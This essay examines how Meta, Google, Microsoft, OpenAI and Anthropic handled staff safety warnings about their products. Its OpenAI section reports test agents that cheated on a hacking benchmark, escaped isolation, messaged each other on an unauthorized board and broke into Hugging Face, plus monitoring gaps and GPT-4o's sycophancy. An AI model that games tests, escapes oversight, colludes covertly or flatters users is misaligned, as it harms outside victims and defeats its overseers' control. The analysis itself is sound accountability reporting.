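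Judges have also questioned Meta's use of lawyers. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that the company could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. Meta called these routine legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted any research findings. Gonzalez Rogers raised her own concerns about how Meta was handling privilege at the hearing where she approved the settlement. (Whether the threat of lawsuits teaches companies not to study their products matters for AI laboratories too.)

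Under the settlement, an independent foundation will study teenagers' well-being using data from Meta users who consent. Teenagers who consent may differ from those who don't, so the findings may not apply to teenagers in general. Unless Meta lets it run experiments, the foundation would also find it hard to tell from data on Instagram use and well-being whether one affects the other, as Meta's researchers did in 2019.

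## The chatbot launches of early 2023 at Microsoft and Google

Staff at Google and Microsoft objected to chatbots before the companies released them, whereas Meta's researchers were studying apps that teenagers had used for years. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and Google opened its own, Bard, to the public six weeks later.

Both chatbots ran on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. These programs can write just as fluently about almost anything, even when what they write is false.

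### Google reverses its decision

Google had a chatbot well before OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, released ChatGPT. It announced the chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google had reason to fear embarrassment as well as harm. In 2015 its photo software had labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". A year later Microsoft had to withdraw Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within 24 hours because it was posting racist messages. Google also had fairly little to lose by being cautious while no rival had a popular chatbot.

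Google was less willing to let its researchers publish their doubts. Later in 2020 it blocked a paper by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. The paper warned that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text. Both women were gone from the company by February 2021, after disputes that also involved work emails Mitchell had saved to a personal account and Gebru's criticism of the company's diversity efforts.

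OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) recounts how Google's priorities changed over nine days. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. He relied on Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of the company's products.

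Jen Gennai, who ran the group that checked products against Google's AI Principles, attended the council's meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would keep to their safety standards. But Pichai had already made his decision when Walker asked for concerns, so the council could more easily influence how Google launched the products than whether it did. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

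That December, Gennai told her group that it might have to compromise on the scores Google used to judge whether products were ready for release. Products would still need 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

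A lower threshold can be sensible, since a company that insists on near-perfection in everything will release nothing. But Gennai gave the pace of releases as her reason, and she cited no new finding that bias was less harmful than Google had thought. Under Barkett and colleagues' test, that would suggest drift.

### The altered review

Google announced Bard in February, and a demonstration of the chatbot included a wrong answer. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion, according to Tercek in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. The same month, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong.

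Shortly before the public launch, Google asked employees to test the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. A third wrote that the chatbot's answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended against the launch in a risk evaluation. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai deleted the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, 16 weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

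Gennai disputed this account of her role. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch".

An anonymous former employee later repeated the allegation in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, adding that managers had refused requests to examine Bard's data more closely because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Google dismissed the claims as old and as reflecting "a single former employee's view". That description may be fair for the remark about the data, but the Times and Bloomberg had each attributed the central allegation about the review to more than one person.

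The two accounts don't conflict on every point, since Gennai could have both added risks to the document and removed the recommendation. If both are right, the senior leaders received a longer list of risks but weren't told that the reviewers thought Google should wait. The leaders may still have known that many employees disliked Bard, because the February note had circulated widely. But they could dismiss a complaint in a message group more easily than a formal recommendation from the company's own reviewers.

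### What the word "experiment" changed

Gennai's main defence was that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead. According to Fox Business, she also argued that previews didn't normally go through all the usual steps. She may have been right about the rules, since two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except at Google Cloud, which had a separate process, and in areas such as biometrics and children's products.

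If so, the label took away the reviewers' most important power, which was to recommend against a release. They could only list the dangers of an experiment, even if its software and faults were identical to those of a finished product. According to employees, Google's leaders had also decided in December that the public might forgive the shortcomings of products that the company called "experiments".

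There is a good case for reviewing a real experiment less strictly. A small release to people who know the product is unfinished puts fewer people at risk and can reveal faults that employees would miss. Google limited Bard's first release and added disclaimers, and some employees thought the company had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than its competitors.

But a lighter review makes sense only if the experiment stays small and a bad result can end it. According to Gennai, the leaders' conditions were further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She mentioned no result that would have made Google withdraw Bard. Google also said it would soon add generative AI to its search engine, whose users had not volunteered to test anything.

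### Microsoft's warnings and the "fix later" email

Microsoft employees raised similar objections in writing about ten months before Google's reviewers did. Ethicists and other staff warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of society. Some argued that search was an especially bad place for a chatbot that made things up. People working on the project also told The New York Times that ethics experts couldn't find out what data OpenAI had used to build the technology it supplied.

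Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people did have access to the training data. She said Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. That probably helped, but Bing still made mistakes, even in the launch demonstration. Fortune (2023) noted that it gave a clothing company's operating margin as 20.7%, when the adjusted figure in the company's report was 19.4%. CNN found that Bing also cited sources that didn't contain the information it attributed to them.

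Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready. This was before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success can't explain why Microsoft set out to build its chatbot. In October, also before the release, Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. Competition may explain why Microsoft then hurried. Some employees feared that ChatGPT would upstage Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

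Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* notes that the Journal also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies. This wasn't an internal warning, because OpenAI was a supplier. It also had a competing chatbot, which gave Microsoft some reason to question OpenAI's motives, but OpenAI knew the model better than anyone else.

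The best-known document from this period is an email by Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment "to worry about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product "is the long-term winner just because ...", and that the difference was sometimes a matter of weeks.

Schillace sent the email in March 2023, after Microsoft had launched the Bing chatbot, so it can't have prompted that launch. It is better evidence of how an executive wanted colleagues to treat later products, which Microsoft was releasing every week. That month Microsoft also laid off the rest of the Ethics and Society team, whose members had been recording their remaining concerns about Bing. Crampton said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

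His reasoning also has a gap. OpenAI had released ChatGPT more than three months earlier, so if being first decided the winner, Microsoft's own chatbot had already lost. And Schillace's rule is safe only for faults that really can be fixed later, which someone has to check before launch. (When the fix-later argument holds in general is a separate question.)

### The test in India

Microsoft had a chance to find some of Bing's faults before the launch, because it had been testing a chatbot in India. According to Fortune (2023), a user there complained about it on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. One post described the chatbot telling a user she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

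After the American launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said the chatbot had operated in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. Releasing a product early to learn from users works only if their complaints reach the people who can fix it, and complaints from India apparently did not reach them.

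A more serious dispute is over which model Microsoft was testing. Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before their first release. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that powered the new Bing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, alleged in 2024, based on what others had told him, that Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India without the board's approval. In an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, he said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

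Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied Kokotajlo's claim. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the claim Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and noted Microsoft's denial.

Other reporting supports Kokotajlo. According to Windows Central, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes a book by Keach Hagey, a Journal reporter, which adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't tell OpenAI's own board about the unapproved test. These accounts may share sources, so they are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

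Microsoft's statements have shifted in emphasis. Parakhin first said there had been no complaints, then admitted there had been some. In February 2023 the company said it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be true, but it leaves open which model answered users two years later. In 2024 Shaw went much further and denied that any OpenAI model was used in the tests.

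If Shaw was right, the joint board had no OpenAI model to review in India, whereas Kokotajlo's account would mean that Microsoft skipped the main safety check the two companies had agreed on. Calling the release in India only a test would be a poor excuse, since members of the public were using the chatbot.

### After release

Bing's faults appeared within days. After the errors in the launch demonstration came out, Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Fortune that it expected mistakes during a "preview period" and needed feedback to correct them. Soon afterwards, the New York Times published a long conversation between the chatbot and its columnist Kevin Roose. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and told him he was "not happily married".

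Microsoft quickly contained Bing's strangest replies. Testers found in the first week that answers went wrong in long conversations, so the company limited people to five inputs per conversation and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. A language model uses the earlier part of a conversation to produce its next reply, so one odd exchange can lead to another. The limit cut these exchanges short but did not fix the model. Microsoft took several months to make longer conversations reliable again, and Bing still often gave wrong answers in June 2023, as Business Today (2023) reported.

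In February 2024, Microsoft investigated further reports of hostile replies, this time from its Copilot chatbot, which had told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't "care if you live or die". According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft said that people had deliberately provoked such replies and that it had strengthened its filters. Such provocation was predictable, since users had done the same to Tay eight years earlier.

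Staff at both companies who warned of false answers were therefore right. Microsoft's employees were also right that the technology could produce disinformation. When Popular Science (2023) asked Bing for articles claiming that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax, the chatbot wrote three, one without any disclaimer.

The worst predictions don't seem to have come true in the first months after launch, at least not on a scale that made the news. No pilot or diver is known to have been harmed by following Bard's advice. News reports did not commonly link Bard to the mass harassment that Gennai's team had feared, or Bing to a flood of disinformation in Facebook groups.

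That is some evidence that the launches were less dangerous than the strongest warnings implied. The testers had described what would happen if somebody followed Bard's advice on, for example, landing a plane, and few people would use a chatbot to learn that. The evidence is weaker for disinformation and harassment, because victims usually can't tell which program wrote a message. A decline in critical thinking would be even harder to trace to Bing and would take far longer than a preview period to appear.

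## OpenAI: safety warnings and release dates, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had set off the rush at Google, soon heard similar complaints from its own staff and went ahead each time. In 2024, some employees objected that testers had too little time before a launch. In 2025, testers sensed that something was wrong with an update to ChatGPT. In 2026, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. A few months later, models under test broke into another company's computers.

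### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had set, although some employees complained. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

A spokeswoman told the Post that OpenAI hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the group responsible for the tests said a week had been long enough to complete them, but that this wasn't the best way to do it. Testers who have one week and know the date of the launch party have good reason not to raise a question that would take a month to answer. In this case the hurry probably did little harm, because employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI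 could have cancelled the party if it had failed.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. They led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote that he was confident the company would build safe AI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His internal warning concerned how OpenAI divided its resources rather than a fault in GPT-4o.

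### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, as the company noted in an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

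The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them on several measures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that the ratings, together with other changes that had each looked useful alone, had weakened the main measure that limited flattery.

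Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experts who know how the model should behave also spent time talking to it, which staff call a "vibe check". Some of them said that it felt slightly off. They didn't name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, but it didn't require new versions to pass a test for it.

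OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had liked it. A week later, it described that decision as "the wrong call".

The testers' warning was very weak because they couldn't quantify their concern or say what they thought would fail. Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern about Challenger's O-rings either, but he could name the part he thought would fail.

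But the measurements were also weaker than they looked, and OpenAI could have worked this out at the time. It had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by users' ratings. If people reward flattery, a model that flatters more will do better on such a test because of that fault. None of the automated tests measured flattery, so they couldn't correct for this. The expert testers were the only remaining check, and they partly noticed the problem.

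By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the update was not working as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch had previously covered mostly harm by malicious users. The company now promised to also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was experts' impressions and the A/B test looked good. Mark Zuckerberg had done the opposite when he vetoed the ban on Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters. OpenAI didn't specify how strong an impression has to be, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it keeps the promise.

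Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The company had little reason to invent a story in which it wrongly overruled its experts, but it had a reason to describe their doubts as vague.

### Two emails about monitoring

By 2026 OpenAI was building agents, models that use software tools and work through long tasks on their own. It tested their hacking ability to learn what safeguards they needed before release. For these tests it turned off some of the protections in customers' versions, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. That is a sound reason, but turning off protections makes it much more important to isolate and monitor the test.

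Months before the tests went wrong, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In the version of the article that Business Standard (2026) reprinted, the employees also said that the company added no security measures in response.

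This is unusually good evidence of a firm's reason for going ahead, because the executives gave the reason at the time, directly to the people who had warned them, and the newspaper saw messages from the exchange. But it is a weaker justification than any of the five common ones, because a release date does not affect whether a test is safe. At best, the executives were claiming that closer monitoring would take time and that the delay would be worse than the risk. They might have been right, but there is no sign that they had estimated the delay or the risk.

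Other staff had raised similar concerns for months, and the two employees told the Times that OpenAI ignored those concerns or acted on them too slowly. Five people told reporters that employees had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. These accounts can't show how often OpenAI's leaders listened to such warnings.

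### What OpenAI noticed before the breach

In July 2026, agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded private code. The agents also got into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

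The agents were trying to score well on a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks looked for ways to cheat, though nobody had told them to.

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in a technical report and a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They show that staff had noticed parts of the problem well before the breach:

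| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
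| 4 to 7 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found signs of a takeover | Rebuilt the service with tighter access, then restarted the hacking tests |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert led responders to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its role |

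The people who investigated the alert in June knew that the agents were passing messages to one another, but eight days later the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of this. The information had not passed from one group to the next within OpenAI, which is what Diane Vaughan meant by structural secrecy at NASA.

OpenAI gave no reason for the advice on 27 June. Agents in a hacking test are meant to attack things, so the on-call staff may have taken an alert about an attack as a sign that the test was working. If so, the mistake was understandable, but an alert read that way could hardly ever have stopped such a test.

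In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. In June nobody could have known that Hugging Face would be the victim, so hindsight is a good defence on that point. But staff had already traced the alert to the right test and could have recommended stopping it, and two of their colleagues had by then complained about the monitoring.

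OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, and flags signs of misbehaviour. The company ran these monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests in which the breach began. OpenAI estimates that the system it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the breach. Still, the two employees had warned about poor monitoring during tests, and these tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI now thinks would have caught the agents.

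The hurry to release models explains less of the breach than the emails suggest. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so it had no release date. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. A deadline for Sol may have affected how OpenAI tested both models, but there is no public evidence of that.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the attack on Hugging Face. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of them took part. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked the groups to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis is therefore good independent evidence about the agents but not about the company's decisions, because the emails, the observation in May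 and the advice in June all came before those dates.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took every report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it was improving its practices as models became more capable, recognized the need to move faster, and had slowed some development to strengthen security. His reply appears in 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, where he does not dispute the emails. The two employees had reached top executives without any trouble and objected to the answer they got, so the existence of channels doesn't address their complaint.

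Pusateri also said that OpenAI acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. Some of those researchers give a different account. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, belittled the work in a shared message channel but later apologized, and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. He said nobody dealt with the report until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly, and that they then responded promptly.

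Employees said that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the everyday decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If so, Altman, who had the most power to delay a release, did not usually weigh the security risks himself.

In OpenAI's defence, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticized Microsoft's tests in India, told the Times that OpenAI's safeguards seemed very poor but that other AI companies were not much better. OpenAI might therefore have had a breach even if its executives had done what the two employees wanted.

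### Paused training and a withheld model

After the breach, OpenAI stopped using the prototype and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. In July, OpenAI had promised a review under its board's Safety and Security Committee and a public report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It delivered the report about a month later.

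OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Acting on the emails would have required roughly that much extra computing power, though a smaller monitoring system might have been enough. Experts estimate that the computing for the breach investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pauses also delayed research that OpenAI had been in a hurry to finish.

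The rule for serious alerts may matter more than the extra monitoring, because in June OpenAI continued a test after an alert. The new system pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff must therefore justify continuing. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, which is also how the Challenger launch went ahead.

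The company also decided to rewrite its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Barkett and colleagues would count a revision that follows a safety finding as a sign of learning, but OpenAI initially played down that connection. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them "in response to this incident" and, separately, because its next model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, so it had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, but both explanations may be true.

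The new measures soon failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run that should have been offline found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A later review found other unauthorized internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI had improved its security after July, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) described the upgrades as insufficient. METR had tested the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own agents, and in October it also reported gaps in that system.

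In September, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, although the agent had done much less damage than the ones in July. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. In June, staff had let a test continue after tracing an alert to misbehaving agents.

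On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised concerns about the model, so OpenAI seems to have heeded a warning before anyone outside the company was hurt.

OpenAI may have learned from July, but waiting had also become easier to defend. Lawmakers were pressing AI laboratories to slow down, and Altman had called for a slowdown himself. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed the decision within a wider push in the industry. OpenAI probably also knew when it withheld the model that the Times was about to report on the two emails, since the report came out the next day and newspapers normally ask for comment before publishing.

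Disagreement continued inside OpenAI after the decision. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Shortly afterward, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits for all AI laboratories.

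## Anthropic: building a technology its own staff call dangerous

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives were trying to convince them of a danger. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its leaders state the danger themselves and give it as a reason to build, so staff don't have to fight to get the basic warning heard. It is harder to establish whether any warning could make the company stop.

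### The founding argument

*Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest early statement of Anthropic's reasoning. The argument has four premises, but Anthropic did not fully spell out the last one until 2026.

Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that very powerful AI is probably coming soon. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and several of the founders had shown in 2019 that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. If the trend held, AI might equal people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. Anthropic conceded that almost everyone who has made such grand claims about their own work has been wrong, and that working on AI might have biased its judgment, but it still thought the forecast too plausible to dismiss.

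The second premise is that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Anthropic compared people supervising an AI more capable than themselves to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It also feared that a race between companies or countries would lead them to release systems they couldn't trust.

Anthropic next claimed that researchers can't solve this problem without frontier models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers against written principles. Anthropic also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers could prove it only by using them.

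The last premise is that a careful company at the front can change how others behave. Anthropic (2026) explained in a post about its safety policy that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its rules and governments might later write similar ones into law. (Whether the argument as a whole is sound is a separate question.)

Needing frontier models for research is a reason to train them but not, by itself, to sell them. Anthropic acted on that distinction once, when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude only after the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot.

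In a 2023 document, the company also admitted that its plan could backfire. It wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on outdated systems. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic's argument that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without acknowledging a change of policy. The 2023 document contains no promise to stay behind the frontier, but it does say that Anthropic generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

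Anthropic also described what would prove its approach wrong. In a "pessimistic" scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI. The company would then have to collect the evidence and warn the world. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it might support halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety. It added that signs of either scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, so the company should assume it might be in one of them until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

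That makes the founding argument better than most justifications from other firms, because Anthropic named a finding that would count against going ahead. But it didn't say what result on what test would show that safety was unsolvable.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was meant to supply that kind of test. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protection against its misuse and theft. This version defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later.

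Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fall behind.

A revision in October 2024 kept the commitment but loosened some of the rules around it. A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, and Anthropic could wait six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. The revision also added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic published its reasons for the changes. Vaughan's account of drift predicts an orderly series of approved changes like this, but a company honestly learning from experience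 would produce one too.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with the third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Its safeguards fall short and a condition about its competitors also holds |
| Strictest safeguards | Requirements for Anthropic, with details to follow | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit" to following alone |
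| Plans for improving safety | Safeguards required at each level | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Regular reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For AI research, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

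Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic's founders feared, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The 2023 commitment did, because it made Anthropic's duty to pause depend only on its own models and safeguards.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason for going ahead was that one developer can't make AI safe by stopping on its own. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

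Anthropic also gave three practical reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American politics had moved towards competition and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. The research organization RAND had described one level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

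Anthropic considered keeping the form of its old commitment by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's intended spirit. In a blunter statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that safety promises by any AI laboratory are worthless, and others asked why a rival should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. The second objection is awkward for the founding argument, because a careful company that sets an example by adopting a strict rule also sets one by dropping it.

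The policy had some of the influence Anthropic wanted. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks for managing risk, and California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require developers to publish them. Anthropic's example probably helped, though it wasn't the only pressure on rivals or lawmakers. A requirement to publish a framework is also much weaker than a duty to pause.

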